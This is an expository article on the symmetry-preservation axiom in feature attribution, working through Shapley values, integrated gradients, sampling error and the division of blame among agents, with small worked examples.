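# Symmetry preservation in feature attribution: when two interchangeable inputs must receive equal blame

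## What symmetry preservation requires, and why equal roles suggest equal blame

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. The model takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and computes an output, such as a score for the label "dog". An attribution method then gives each input a number for how much it contributed to that output. Symmetry preservation requires the method to give two inputs the same number if swapping them never changes the model's output and they have the same value and the same reference value for comparison. This form of the requirement comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which drew on the economics of cost sharing.

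### Attributions, baselines and the basic axioms

The model is a function F of n inputs, and the input under examination is x = (x₁, …, xₙ). Attribution compares x with a second input, the baseline x′. Sundararajan and colleagues motivate the baseline by observing that people who blame a cause compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The baseline represents the absence of the cause. They use a black image for image models and a vector of zeros for text models, and they recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero, so that the attributions account for the output at x. The attribution is a vector A(x, x′, F) = (A₁, …, Aₙ).

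An attribution explains a comparison with a baseline, so changing the baseline can change the attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the function F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). They apply integrated gradients, which moves all inputs in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values and credits each input with the change in output due to its own movement. From the baseline (0, 0), each input receives 1/2. From the baseline (1, 0), the first input never moves, so the second receives the whole output of 1.

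There is rarely a known right answer against which to check an attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues considered empirical tests, such as altering the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring how far the score falls. But the altered images can be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. They found no test that could separate the errors of a model from the errors of an attribution method, so they turned to axioms, properties that a method ought to have whatever the model. Four of them matter throughout:

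- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. A₁ + … + Aₙ = F(x) − F(x′).
- *Dummy*: an input on which the function does not depend receives zero. If changing xᵢ alone never changes F, then Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = 0.
- *Linearity*: the attribution for a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. A(x, x′, aF + bG) = a·A(x, x′, F) + b·A(x, x′, G).
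- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions, whatever their internal wiring. If M(z) = N(z) for every z, then A(x, x′, M) = A(x, x′, N).

In simple cases, these four axioms determine the attributions uniquely. For F = 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), linearity lets us attribute 2x₁ and x₂ separately and add the results. In each part, dummy gives the irrelevant input zero and completeness gives the other input the full change, so the attributions must be (2, 1).

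When the inputs interact, the four axioms no longer determine the attributions. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), completeness fixes only the total, which is 1. A method that raises x₁ first and then x₂ gives all the credit to x₂, because the output stays at 0 until x₂ moves. The opposite order gives all the credit to x₁. Both results look arbitrary, since the two inputs have the same role in the function. Both methods satisfy all four axioms, but symmetry preservation rules them out.

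### The requirement and its three conditions

Sundararajan and colleagues build the definition in two steps. Two inputs are symmetric with respect to F if swapping them does not change the function. For a function of two inputs, this means F(u, v) = F(v, u) for all values of u and v. A method is symmetry-preserving if symmetric inputs receive identical attributions whenever they have identical values in the input and identical values in the baseline. In symbols:

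If F is symmetric in i and j, xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = Aⱼ(x, x′, F).

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example of the logistic model Sigmoid(x₁ + x₂ + …), where Sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The function depends only on the sum, so x₁ and x₂ are symmetric. If both are 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline, a symmetry-preserving method must give them the same attribution. If the model has no other inputs, the output rises from Sigmoid(0) = 0.5 to Sigmoid(2) ≈ 0.881. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to this difference of about 0.381, so each input receives about 0.190. Without completeness, the two attributions would only have to be equal, so a method that returned 7 for both inputs would also preserve symmetry in this example.

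The requirement applies only when the function is symmetric in the two inputs, their values are equal, and their baseline values are equal. If any of these conditions fails, a method may divide the credit equally or unequally.

The function must be symmetric at all input values, not only at the input being explained. Swapping the entries of (1, 1) leaves any function's output unchanged, so checking that point alone cannot show whether the function is symmetric. For instance, x₁ + x₂² is not symmetric, because it equals 3 at (2, 1) and 5 at (1, 2). The symmetry must also be exact, so a logistic model with weights of 1 and 1.001 does not meet the condition, however similar the two inputs are in practice.

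Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with unequal input values, using the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The function is symmetric and the baseline values are equal. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line from baseline to input, so the output equals x₁. Another method moves the inputs from their baseline values one at a time and averages over the two possible orders. In either order the output stays at 0 until the second move, so each input receives 1/2. Both methods preserve symmetry, and Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result to the other "somewhat subjective". Stronger axioms, such as those in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) and *Feature Attribution from First Principles*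 (2025), also cover inputs with unequal values.

Unequal baseline values matter even for a simple sum. In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) consider f = x₁ + x₂ at an input with two equal entries and a baseline (b₁, b₂). Averaging over the two orders gives the inputs shares of x₁ − b₁ and x₂ − b₂. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0.5), the shares are 1 and 0.5, which seems right because the first input has moved twice as far from its baseline. Gevaert and Saeys count this as a violation of "functional symmetry", their version of the axiom, because they treat the baseline as part of the method and so blame the method for unequal baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues treat the baseline as part of the question, so under their definition the same method does not violate symmetry.

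### Blame, credit and equal treatment of equals

The vocabulary of attribution comes from how people talk about responsibility. Sundararajan and colleagues informally describe attribution as assigning the blame or credit for an output to the inputs. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) write about apportioning blame for the entire difference between F(x) and F(x′).

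Suppose two factories release the same amount of the same chemical into a river, and the fish die only because the total passes a threshold that neither factory would have reached alone. Neither factory should be blamed more than the other, because no difference between them could justify a larger share, even if it is hard to say how much of the harm "belongs" to one of them. The product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) is a simple case of the same situation. Sundararajan and colleagues write that inputs that play exactly the same role in the network ought to receive the same attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi call the axiom "a natural requirement with obvious justification" and give no further argument.

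The idea that like cases should be treated alike is much older than machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Plato's *Laws* and to Aristotle's *Politics* and *Nicomachean Ethics*. In *Fair Distribution*, the economist Moulin observes that the interesting word in Aristotle's version is "relevant", since people should be treated differently in proportion to their relevant differences. He gives the example of four children who each have a claim to one flute. The first has the fewest toys, the second has cleaned and repaired the flute, the third is the son of its owner, and the fourth can play it. The maxim can't determine who should get the flute until someone decides which of these differences is relevant.

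Moulin's simplest model assumes that each person has a numerical claim and that nothing else may justify a difference in shares, so two people with identical claims must receive the same share. Economists call this equal treatment of equals. In Sudhölter's version for cost sharing, participants with the same demands pay the same amounts. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a cost-sharing problem is mathematically an attribution problem with the baseline fixed at zero. F is the cost of a project, the inputs are the participants' demands, and the attributions are their bills. Symmetry preservation is therefore equal treatment of equals where only differences in the inputs' roles in the function, their values or their baseline values can justify different attributions. Differences in their names, their places in the network's wiring or their histories in the training data cannot.

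Equal treatment of equals is a weak principle. It places no limit on how differently two people may be treated if their claims differ by a penny. Envy-freeness, a stronger standard, requires that nobody prefer another person's bundle to their own. It implies equal treatment for people with the same preferences, but the converse is false. In attribution, a rule that divides F(x) − F(x′) evenly among all inputs, whatever the model, preserves symmetry and also satisfies completeness, linearity and implementation invariance. But it violates the dummy axiom, because it gives a pixel that has no effect on the output the same share as one that decides it. A rule that returns zero for every input also preserves symmetry, and it satisfies every basic axiom except completeness.

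Symmetry preservation is used with other requirements to narrow the choice to a single method. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley used a similar axiom in this way to arrive at one rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players in a game. Sundararajan and colleagues used theirs to argue that integrated gradients is uniquely determined, but later counterexamples refuted that claim.

### The relabelling argument

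The statement that "nothing distinguishes" two inputs becomes precise if one asks what would happen if they exchanged names. Let P be the operation that swaps entries i and j of a list. To rename the inputs of a model, swap the entries of x and of x′, and replace F by F∘P⁻¹, the function that first undoes the swap and then applies F. The renamed model has the same output as before. Relabelling invariance is the requirement that the attributions change places in the same way and do not otherwise change:

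A(Px, Px′, F∘P⁻¹) = P A(x, x′, F).

For F = 2x₁ + x₂ at (3, 5) with baseline (0, 0), the basic axioms give attributions of (6, 5). Swapping the two variables changes the function to x₁ + 2x₂, the input to (5, 3), and the attributions to (5, 6).

When inputs are renamed, their baseline values must be reordered to match. Gevaert and Saeys show this with the function x₁ + x₂² + x₃³ and a method that scores each input by the output when all other inputs are set to their baseline values. They cycle the names of the three inputs but not the baseline values b₁, b₂ and b₃. This changes the score of the originally second input, which has value z₂, from b₁ + z₂² + b₃³ to b₃ + z₂² + b₂³. The two expressions match if b₁ = b₂ = b₃. Cycling the baseline values as well removes the discrepancy.

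Now apply the swap to a case that meets all three conditions of symmetry preservation. F is symmetric in i and j, so F∘P⁻¹ = F. The two values are equal, so Px = x. The two baseline values are equal, so Px′ = x′. The left-hand side of the equation is then simply A(x, x′, F), and the equation becomes

A(x, x′, F) = P A(x, x′, F).

Entry i of the right-hand side is Aⱼ, so Aᵢ = Aⱼ. The proof uses each condition for one purpose, which explains why the definition has only these three. The proof also makes the intuition about blame easier to defend, because anyone who accepts that names should not matter, and that the method may use only F, x and x′, must also accept symmetry preservation.

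Gevaert and Saeys give the same argument for cooperative games, where players replace inputs and relabelling invariance is called "anonymity". In games, equal treatment can also imply anonymity. Malawski (2002) proved that for linear rules with the dummy property, equal treatment is equivalent to symmetry, a word game theorists often use for anonymity.

Attribution methods have more freedom, because inputs have values whereas players are only present or absent. For example, a method for two-input models could average over both orders when the inputs have equal values and equal baseline values, and otherwise always raise x₁ first. This method preserves symmetry, but for x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) it returns (0, 3) at both (1, 3) and (3, 1). Given the result at (1, 3), relabelling invariance would require (3, 0) at (3, 1). Relabelling invariance is therefore a stronger property than symmetry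 preservation.

### Three routes to unequal shares

If a method gives unequal shares in a case that meets the three conditions, it must break one of the proof's assumptions, which it can do in three ways.

Without symmetry preservation, an attribution can depend on how the inputs are numbered. Gevaert and Saeys describe random-order values, which average each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added, with a weight on each order. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), a weight of 0.7 on the order "x₁, then x₂" and 0.3 on the reverse gives x₁ an attribution of 0.3 and x₂ an attribution of 0.7. These still add up to 1, but they differ only because of how the inputs are numbered.

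An attribution can depend on how the network is built. The function max(x₁, x₂) is symmetric, but an engineer may build it as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The two inputs take different paths through this network, so a method that works backwards through it can give them different attributions. Swapping the inputs' names produces a different network, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so the proof no longer applies. Sundararajan and colleagues show two networks with identical outputs for which two well-known methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, give different attributions.

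That example shows a failure of implementation invariance, which Sarpong and Commey note neither implies symmetry nor follows from it. The weighted orders above give the same answer for every network that computes the same function, but they violate symmetry. A method that returned the network's number of layers as every input's share would preserve symmetry, but its answer would depend only on how the network was built.

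It can also depend on something outside F, x and x′, usually the data. Some methods compare the input with the whole training distribution instead of a single baseline. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) restates an example by Sundararajan and Najmi in which the function is x₁ + x₂ and the input is (2, 2). The attributions are 1 − p and 1 − q, where p and q are probabilities from the distributions of the two inputs, so the attributions differ whenever p and q differ. The two works disagree about whether this is a defect.

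Like the data, a causal graph, a diagram of which inputs influence which others, can lead a method to give symmetric inputs unequal shares. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) guarantees equal shares only if the two inputs also have the same parents and children in the graph and interchangeable mechanisms. A method that estimates its answer from random samples may also give symmetric inputs slightly different shares on any one run.

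These three routes organise the cases that follow and help to separate mistakes from deliberate choices. Hardly anyone would defend an input's number as a relevant difference in Aristotle's sense, but a causal graph may well contain such a difference.

### Equal shares do not prove equal roles

Symmetry preservation requires equal attributions when the function is symmetric, but inputs can also receive equal attributions when it is not. For example, the function x₁ + x₂² is not symmetric, but at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), every method that satisfies linearity, dummy and completeness attributes exactly 1 to each input.

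Sundararajan and Najmi found a more extreme case in a method that uses the training data. The method reveals the inputs one at a time. At each step, it averages the model's output over the training examples that match x on every revealed input, and credits the change in that average to the newest input. It then averages each input's credit over all orders. Suppose x is in the training data and none of its values occurs in any other example. Revealing any one input then leaves x as the only matching example, so the first input in each order receives the whole change and the rest receive zero. Averaged over all orders, every input receives the same share, whatever the model is.

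They illustrate the danger with a linear model of diabetes progression, built from a data set of 442 patients with ten inputs each. Seven of the inputs, including sex, have no effect on the output. The other three have coefficients of 399 for body mass index, 291 for one blood serum measurement and 4.9 for blood pressure. A tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to make every value unique, and all ten inputs then receive identical attributions. An analyst who took equal attributions as proof of equal roles would wrongly conclude that sex matters as much as body mass index.

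## Shapley values: averaging over the order in which inputs change

A method that raises the inputs one at a time in a fixed order gives all the credit for x₁x₂ at (1, 1) to whichever input changes last. The Shapley value avoids choosing an order by averaging each input's credit over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a rule for dividing what a group of people earn together, and researchers later adopted it as a way to attribute a model's output to its inputs.

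### Shapley's axioms and formula

Shapley studied cooperative games. Such a game has n players and a function v that gives a number v(S) for every coalition S, that is, every subset of the players. The number v(S) is what the members of S can earn by themselves, and the empty coalition earns 0. A *value* is a rule that takes any game and returns a payment φᵢ(v) for each player i. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) lists the four axioms that Shapley's theorem needs:

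- *Efficiency*: the payments add up to what all the players earn together.
- *Linearity*: the payments for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the payments. Textbooks often use a weaker form, additivity, which covers only plain sums.
- *Null player*: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- *Symmetry*: two interchangeable players receive the same payment.

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, call players i and j interchangeable if they contribute the same amount to every coalition S that contains neither of them, so that v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}). The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* instead defines symmetry as invariance to relabelling, which means that renaming the players doesn't change what each is paid. Malawski showed that the two versions are equivalent for linear rules with the dummy property, so either can be used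 here.

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] · [v(S) − v(S∖{i})]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The difference v(S) − v(S∖{i}) is i's marginal contribution, the amount i adds by joining the rest of S. The fraction in front is the share of all n! orders in which the other members of S arrive before i and everyone else arrives after. With three players i, j and k, i arrives first in 1/3 of the orders, last in 1/3, after only j in 1/6, and after only k in 1/6. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average marginal contribution when the players arrive in a random order.

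The standard proof of uniqueness writes any game as a weighted sum of simple games, one for each non-empty coalition T, in which a coalition earns 1 if it includes all of T and 0 otherwise. In such a game, players outside T are null players and receive zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes each share 1/|T|. Linearity then determines the shares in every other game. Without symmetry, the other axioms would not determine how the members of T divide the 1.

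### From a model to a game

To apply this to a model F with input x and baseline x′, treat the inputs as players. A coalition S is the set of inputs that have taken their actual values while the rest stay at the baseline. Its earnings are

v(S) = F(xᵢ for i in S, x′ᵢ for the rest) − F(x′).

Subtracting F(x′) ensures that the empty coalition has a value of 0. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) gives the example of a black-and-white image of 256 × 256 pixels, divided into four squares that each count as one player. The coalition of the top-right and bottom-left squares is the image with the other two squares blacked out. Grouping the pixels reduces the computation, since four players have only 16 coalitions.

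Efficiency in the game becomes completeness for the attribution method. An input that F does not depend on is a null player, so the dummy axiom also holds. To show symmetry preservation, suppose F is symmetric in inputs i and j, with xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ. For any S that contains neither, the coalitions S ∪ {i} and S ∪ {j} correspond to lists of input values that are identical except that entries i and j are swapped. F has the same output for both lists, so i and j are interchangeable players and receive equal shares.

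### One order violates symmetry

For x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the two orders give:

| Order | Output along the way | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 0 → 0 → 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 0 → 0 → 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Either order alone violates symmetry preservation, and averaging the two restores equality.

The same thing happens with more inputs. The function x₁(x₂ + x₃) is symmetric in x₂ and x₃ but not in x₁. At (1, 1, 1) with baseline (0, 0, 0), the output is 2, and the six orders give:

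| Order | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Swapping x₂ and x₃ in any order gives another order, in which x₃ receives what x₂ received in the first. The average gives both orders the same weight, so x₂ and x₃ receive equal attributions. This argument works for any number of inputs.

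Two interchangeable inputs can receive unequal shares even when every input comes first, second and last equally often. For example, averaging over only the orders (x₁, x₂, x₃), (x₂, x₃, x₁) and (x₃, x₁, x₂) gives x₂ a share of 2/3 and x₃ a share of 1/3. This happens because x₂ and x₃ receive credit only if x₁ has already changed, and in these orders x₁ changes before x₂ twice but before x₃ only once.

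Unequal weights on the orders can also be deliberate. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* cites a theorem by Weber, who replaced symmetry with monotonicity, the requirement that nobody receives a negative payment in a game where adding players never lowers the earnings. The rules that satisfy the resulting axioms are exactly the random-order values, which use a weighted average over orders. A designer can choose weights that give some players priority over others, and the payments still add up to the total earnings.

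### Two culprits: necessary causes and sufficient causes

Suppose two people each do something wrong and harm follows. The harm may require both acts, as with the two factories, where only their combined waste is enough to kill the fish. This is the logical function AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Or either act alone may be enough to cause the whole harm, as when two people each put a lethal dose in the same drink. This is OR, which is 1 if at least one input is 1.

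A common way to judge responsibility is to ask what would have happened without a given person. For a model, this means resetting one input to its baseline and measuring how far the output falls. The table compares this removal method with the Shapley value at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0):

| Function | Removing one input at a time | Sum | Shapley value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | (1, 1) | 2 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 |
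| OR | (0, 0) | 0 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 |

For AND, removing either input prevents the whole harm, so the removal method assigns full blame to each. For OR, removing one input changes nothing, so neither receives any blame, although together they caused the harm. The method preserves symmetry in both cases, but its scores do not add up to the outcome. Rescaling them to add up to 1 would work for AND but not for OR, where both scores are zero.

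Jackson and colleagues motivate Shapley's rule with the AND case for any number of players. Every player is essential, so each one's marginal contribution to the full group is 1. They cannot all receive that much because the total to divide is only 1.

With two inputs, the Shapley value of an input is the average of two numbers: what it adds when it is the only one present, and what is lost when it alone is removed. These are 0 and 1 for AND, and 1 and 0 for OR, so both averages are 1/2. Making the scores add up therefore removes the difference between the two cases. An investigator who wants to know whether stopping one culprit would have prevented the harm needs the removal scores.

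*Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) places this contrast in a wider classification, in which random-order values satisfy efficiency and semivalues satisfy symmetry. A semivalue weights a player's marginal contributions by the size of the coalition the player joins, so removal is the semivalue that puts all its weight on the largest coalition. Shapley's theorem implies that the Shapley value is the only rule in both families.

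### Blame among several agents

Researchers who study responsibility among people or autonomous systems use the same symmetry axiom. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) begins with 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If at least 10 overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least 10 others to overfish, so he overfishes too, and the fish die out. An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner blames a person according to how much he believed he could change the outcome, and at what cost. It gives every fisherman almost no blame even though the group is clearly to blame, which is the same problem as with OR.

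Friedenberg and Halpern first measure a group's blame by how far its members could have reduced the chance of the outcome by coordinating, and how burdensome that would have been. They then divide the blame of the whole group among its members under three axioms. Efficiency requires the individual shares to add up to the group's blame. Symmetry requires that renaming the agents does not affect their blame. Strong monotonicity requires that if an agent contributes at least as much to every group's blame in one scenario as in another, the agent receives at least as much blame in the first scenario as in the second. A 1985 theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young shows that only the Shapley value satisfies all three. If all 100 fishermen are in the same position, symmetry and efficiency are enough to give each of them one hundredth of the group's blame, without computing the Shapley value.

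The axiom still allows people who did the same thing to receive different blame if they differ in a relevant way, such as how much acting otherwise would have cost them. In another example by Friedenberg and Halpern, a bill needs four yes votes from a committee of seven, and it fails because five members vote no. Two of the five have the same beliefs about the others, but changing her vote would have cost one of them 2,000 and the other 500. Their blame is about 0.073 and 0.120 respectively.

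The order in which people act can also be a relevant difference. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Ferey and Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to legal cases in which the damage each person causes depends on what earlier people did. In those cases, the actual order of events helps determine v. Shapley's formula averages over hypothetical orders, but v still depends on the actual one.

The philosopher D. E. Cooper argued that collective blame cannot always be divided among individuals, just as a stew's flavour can come from the combination of ingredients and not in fixed amounts from each. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest that he would reject efficiency in such cases. Symmetry can still hold, since two equal members could both receive no individual share. The legal rule of joint and several liability also departs from efficiency, but there the individual liabilities add up to more than the damages,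 because an injured party can recover the full amount from any one defendant. This resembles the removal score of (1, 1) for AND. However, Friedenberg and Halpern think the rule reflects legal considerations other than blame, and a defendant who has paid in full can try to recover part of the money from the others.

Only experiments can show whether people blame equal contributors equally. Friedenberg and Halpern intended their definition to describe how people assign blame as well as to guide how they should. They planned experiments on two of its assumptions: that the difficulty of coordination affects how much people blame a group, and that a person's marginal contribution affects their share of the blame. If people turned out to blame whoever acted last, that would be evidence against the Shapley value as a description of how people assign blame, but not necessarily as a standard for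 how they should.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study agents that make a series of decisions together. The blame to be divided is the difference between the best reward the agents could have achieved and the reward they did achieve. In one experiment, four agents move through a graph and earn a reward at each step only if at least m of them choose the lower level. All four always choose the upper level, so they never earn the reward.

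The results follow the same pattern as the AND and OR examples. Suppose we score each agent by the improvement it could have made alone. When m = 1, any agent could have fixed the problem alone, so each one receives the entire loss and the scores add up to four times the loss. When m = 2, no agent could have fixed it alone, so all four receive zero. The Shapley values add up to the whole loss for every m.

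Triantafyllou and colleagues also found a drawback of the Shapley value. They want a method to satisfy performance monotonicity, which means that an agent's blame never rises when it switches to a policy that improves the group's performance. They prove that no method can have this property while also satisfying efficiency, symmetry and a version of the null-player axiom. In a second experiment, one agent used a prediction of another's behaviour to decide when to override its moves. Under the Shapley value, the overriding agent's blame was not lowest when its prediction was correct, so it had an incentive to act on a wrong prediction. Their alternative, average participation, keeps symmetry but gives up efficiency, because it distributes less than the full loss. It satisfies only a weaker form of performance monotonicity.

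### Unequal values: the minimum of two inputs

In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gave (1, 0), while the Shapley value, which averages over both orders, gave (1/2, 1/2). Raising only x₁ gives min(1, 0) = 0, raising only x₂ gives min(0, 3) = 0, and raising both gives 1. These are the same outputs as for AND, so x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable players in this game, and Shapley's symmetry axiom requires equal shares even though the inputs have different values.

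Symmetry preservation allows both answers because the input values are unequal. The two axioms differ because a game contains less information than a function. It includes only the function's outputs at the 2ⁿ points where each input has either its baseline or its actual value. Integrated gradients also uses the outputs in between, which here depend only on x₁.

Either answer is defensible. Lowering x₂ slightly from 3 would not change the output, which supports giving it no credit. But resetting x₂ to 0 would reduce the output to 0, which supports giving it as much credit as x₁. Integrated gradients can also change sharply when the inputs change only slightly. The method gives all the credit to x₁ at (1, 1.001) and all of it to x₂ at (1.001, 1), while the Shapley value gives equal shares at both points.

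Sundararajan and colleagues use the example to show that their argument for integrated gradients depends on allowing only one path from baseline to input. If a method may average over several paths, the Shapley value satisfies the same axioms. In this setting they call it Shapley–Shubik, after a 1971 work that used it for cost sharing.

### Is the symmetry axiom redundant?

The Shapley value became popular in machine learning through Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proposed SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and justified it with three properties:

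- *Local accuracy*: the attributions and a base value add up to the model's output.
- *Missingness*: an input that is absent from the example receives zero.
- *Consistency*: if a model changes so that an input's marginal contribution rises or stays the same whatever other inputs are present, its attribution does not fall.

Their first theorem states that only the Shapley value has all three properties. They rely on Young's theorem, which also requires symmetry, an axiom they call "redundant in this setting" because they believed consistency implied it.

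Van Batenburg's thesis refutes this with a counterexample. His method removes the inputs in one fixed order and credits each input with the resulting fall in output. Suppose the output is 3 with both inputs present, 1 with either one alone and 0 with neither, as for x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Removing x₁ first lowers the output from 3 to 1, and removing x₂ then lowers it from 1 to 0. So x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 1, although the inputs are interchangeable and the Shapley value gives each 1.5.

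The method has all three properties. The falls add up to the total change, so local accuracy holds. Absent inputs receive zero by definition. Each input's attribution is one of its marginal contributions, so if none of those decreases, neither does the attribution. Van Batenburg traces the mistake to a step in Lundberg and Lee's proof where they swap two inputs. The swap is valid only if the method is already symmetric.

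The counterexample comes from a bachelor's thesis, but anyone can check it by hand. There are many others. Any random-order value gives each input a weighted average of its marginal contributions, with weights that do not depend on the model, so it satisfies consistency. The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on the two orders of x₁x₂ would also give a counterexample.

Adding symmetry back can create a conflict with the other properties if the axiom also covers absent inputs. Van Batenburg considers one present and one absent input that are interchangeable in the model. Missingness requires the absent input to receive zero, and symmetry then requires the same for the present one, so no attribution accounts for the change in output. He therefore applies symmetry and consistency only to the inputs that are present. He proves that only the Shapley value satisfies these restricted versions together with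 local accuracy and missingness, by translating the model into a game and applying Young's theorem.

SHAP's formula still gives interchangeable inputs equal shares. The refutation applies to Lundberg and Lee's claim that every method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. A fixed-order method violates neither, so any objection to it must be based on symmetry. Sarpong and Commey still repeated the original theorem, without a symmetry axiom, in 2026.

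### Sampling a few orders makes equal inputs unequal by chance

The exact formula is practical only for small numbers of inputs. Ten inputs can change in 3,628,800 different orders. They form only 1,024 coalitions, but that number doubles with each added input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a 100 × 100 pixel image, which has 10,000 inputs. Evaluating a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, compared with 20 to 300 for integrated gradients. The partly changed images may also be very different from anything in the training data.

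Programs therefore often average over a limited number of randomly drawn orders. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), each order gives all the credit to whichever input moves last, so drawing an order is like tossing a fair coin. With an odd number of orders, the two shares cannot be equal. With ten orders, they are equal only if each input moves last exactly five times (probability 252/1,024, or about 25%). In the other 75% of runs, two inputs with identical roles receive different shares.

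With m sampled orders, each share has a standard deviation of 1/(2√m) around 1/2. This is 0.05 for 100 orders and 0.005 for 10,000, so making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many orders. With 100 orders, the shares are 0.45 and 0.55 or further apart in more than a third of runs. An analyst who sees such a gap should repeat the calculation with new random orders before concluding that the inputs play different roles.

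If the program uses the same orders for all inputs, the shares still add up to exactly the full change, because the changes along each order do. Lundberg and Lee describe methods that draw a separate sample for each input, and with these the total can be wrong too.

Lundberg and Lee also proposed Kernel SHAP, which estimates all the shares together. It runs the model on various coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs, with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. The regression returns the exact Shapley values if it includes every coalition, but a random sample of coalitions can again give interchangeable inputs different shares. For x₁x₂, suppose the sample includes the coalition of x₁ alone but not that of x₂ alone. The output for x₁ alone is 0, so the regression gives x₁ a share of 0 and, because the shares must add up to 1, gives x₂ a share of 1.

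Pairing each sampled order with its reverse gives exactly (1/2, 1/2) for x₁x₂, but it does not preserve symmetry for every function. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the order (x₁, x₂, x₃) gives all the credit to x₃, and its reverse gives it all to x₁. The average is (1/2, 0, 1/2), which leaves x₂ with nothing even though all three inputs have the same role.

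## Integrated gradients: why the straight path gives symmetric inputs equal shares

The Shapley value treats interchangeable inputs equally by averaging over every order in which the inputs could change. Integrated gradients (IG) doesn't need this averaging because it moves all the inputs from baseline to actual value together, along a straight line. If two inputs have the same baseline and the same actual value, they stay equal along the whole path, so a function that is symmetric in them responds equally to both, and IG gives them equal shares.

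### Path methods and their integrals

A path is a function γ(t) that gives a list of input values for each time t from 0 to 1, with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. In a short time dt, input i moves by γᵢ′(t) dt. The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ alone changes, so this movement changes the output by the derivative times the distance moved. A path method adds up these changes along the whole path:

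Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt.

IG uses the straight line γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′). Each input then moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which comes out of the integral:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

An input's attribution is therefore its total change along the path times the average derivative along that path. Sundararajan and colleagues took the formula from cost sharing, where economists call it the Aumann–Shapley method after a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley.

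Integrated gradients averages derivatives along a path because the derivative at the input alone can miss an effect completely. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0. On the line from 0 to 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1.

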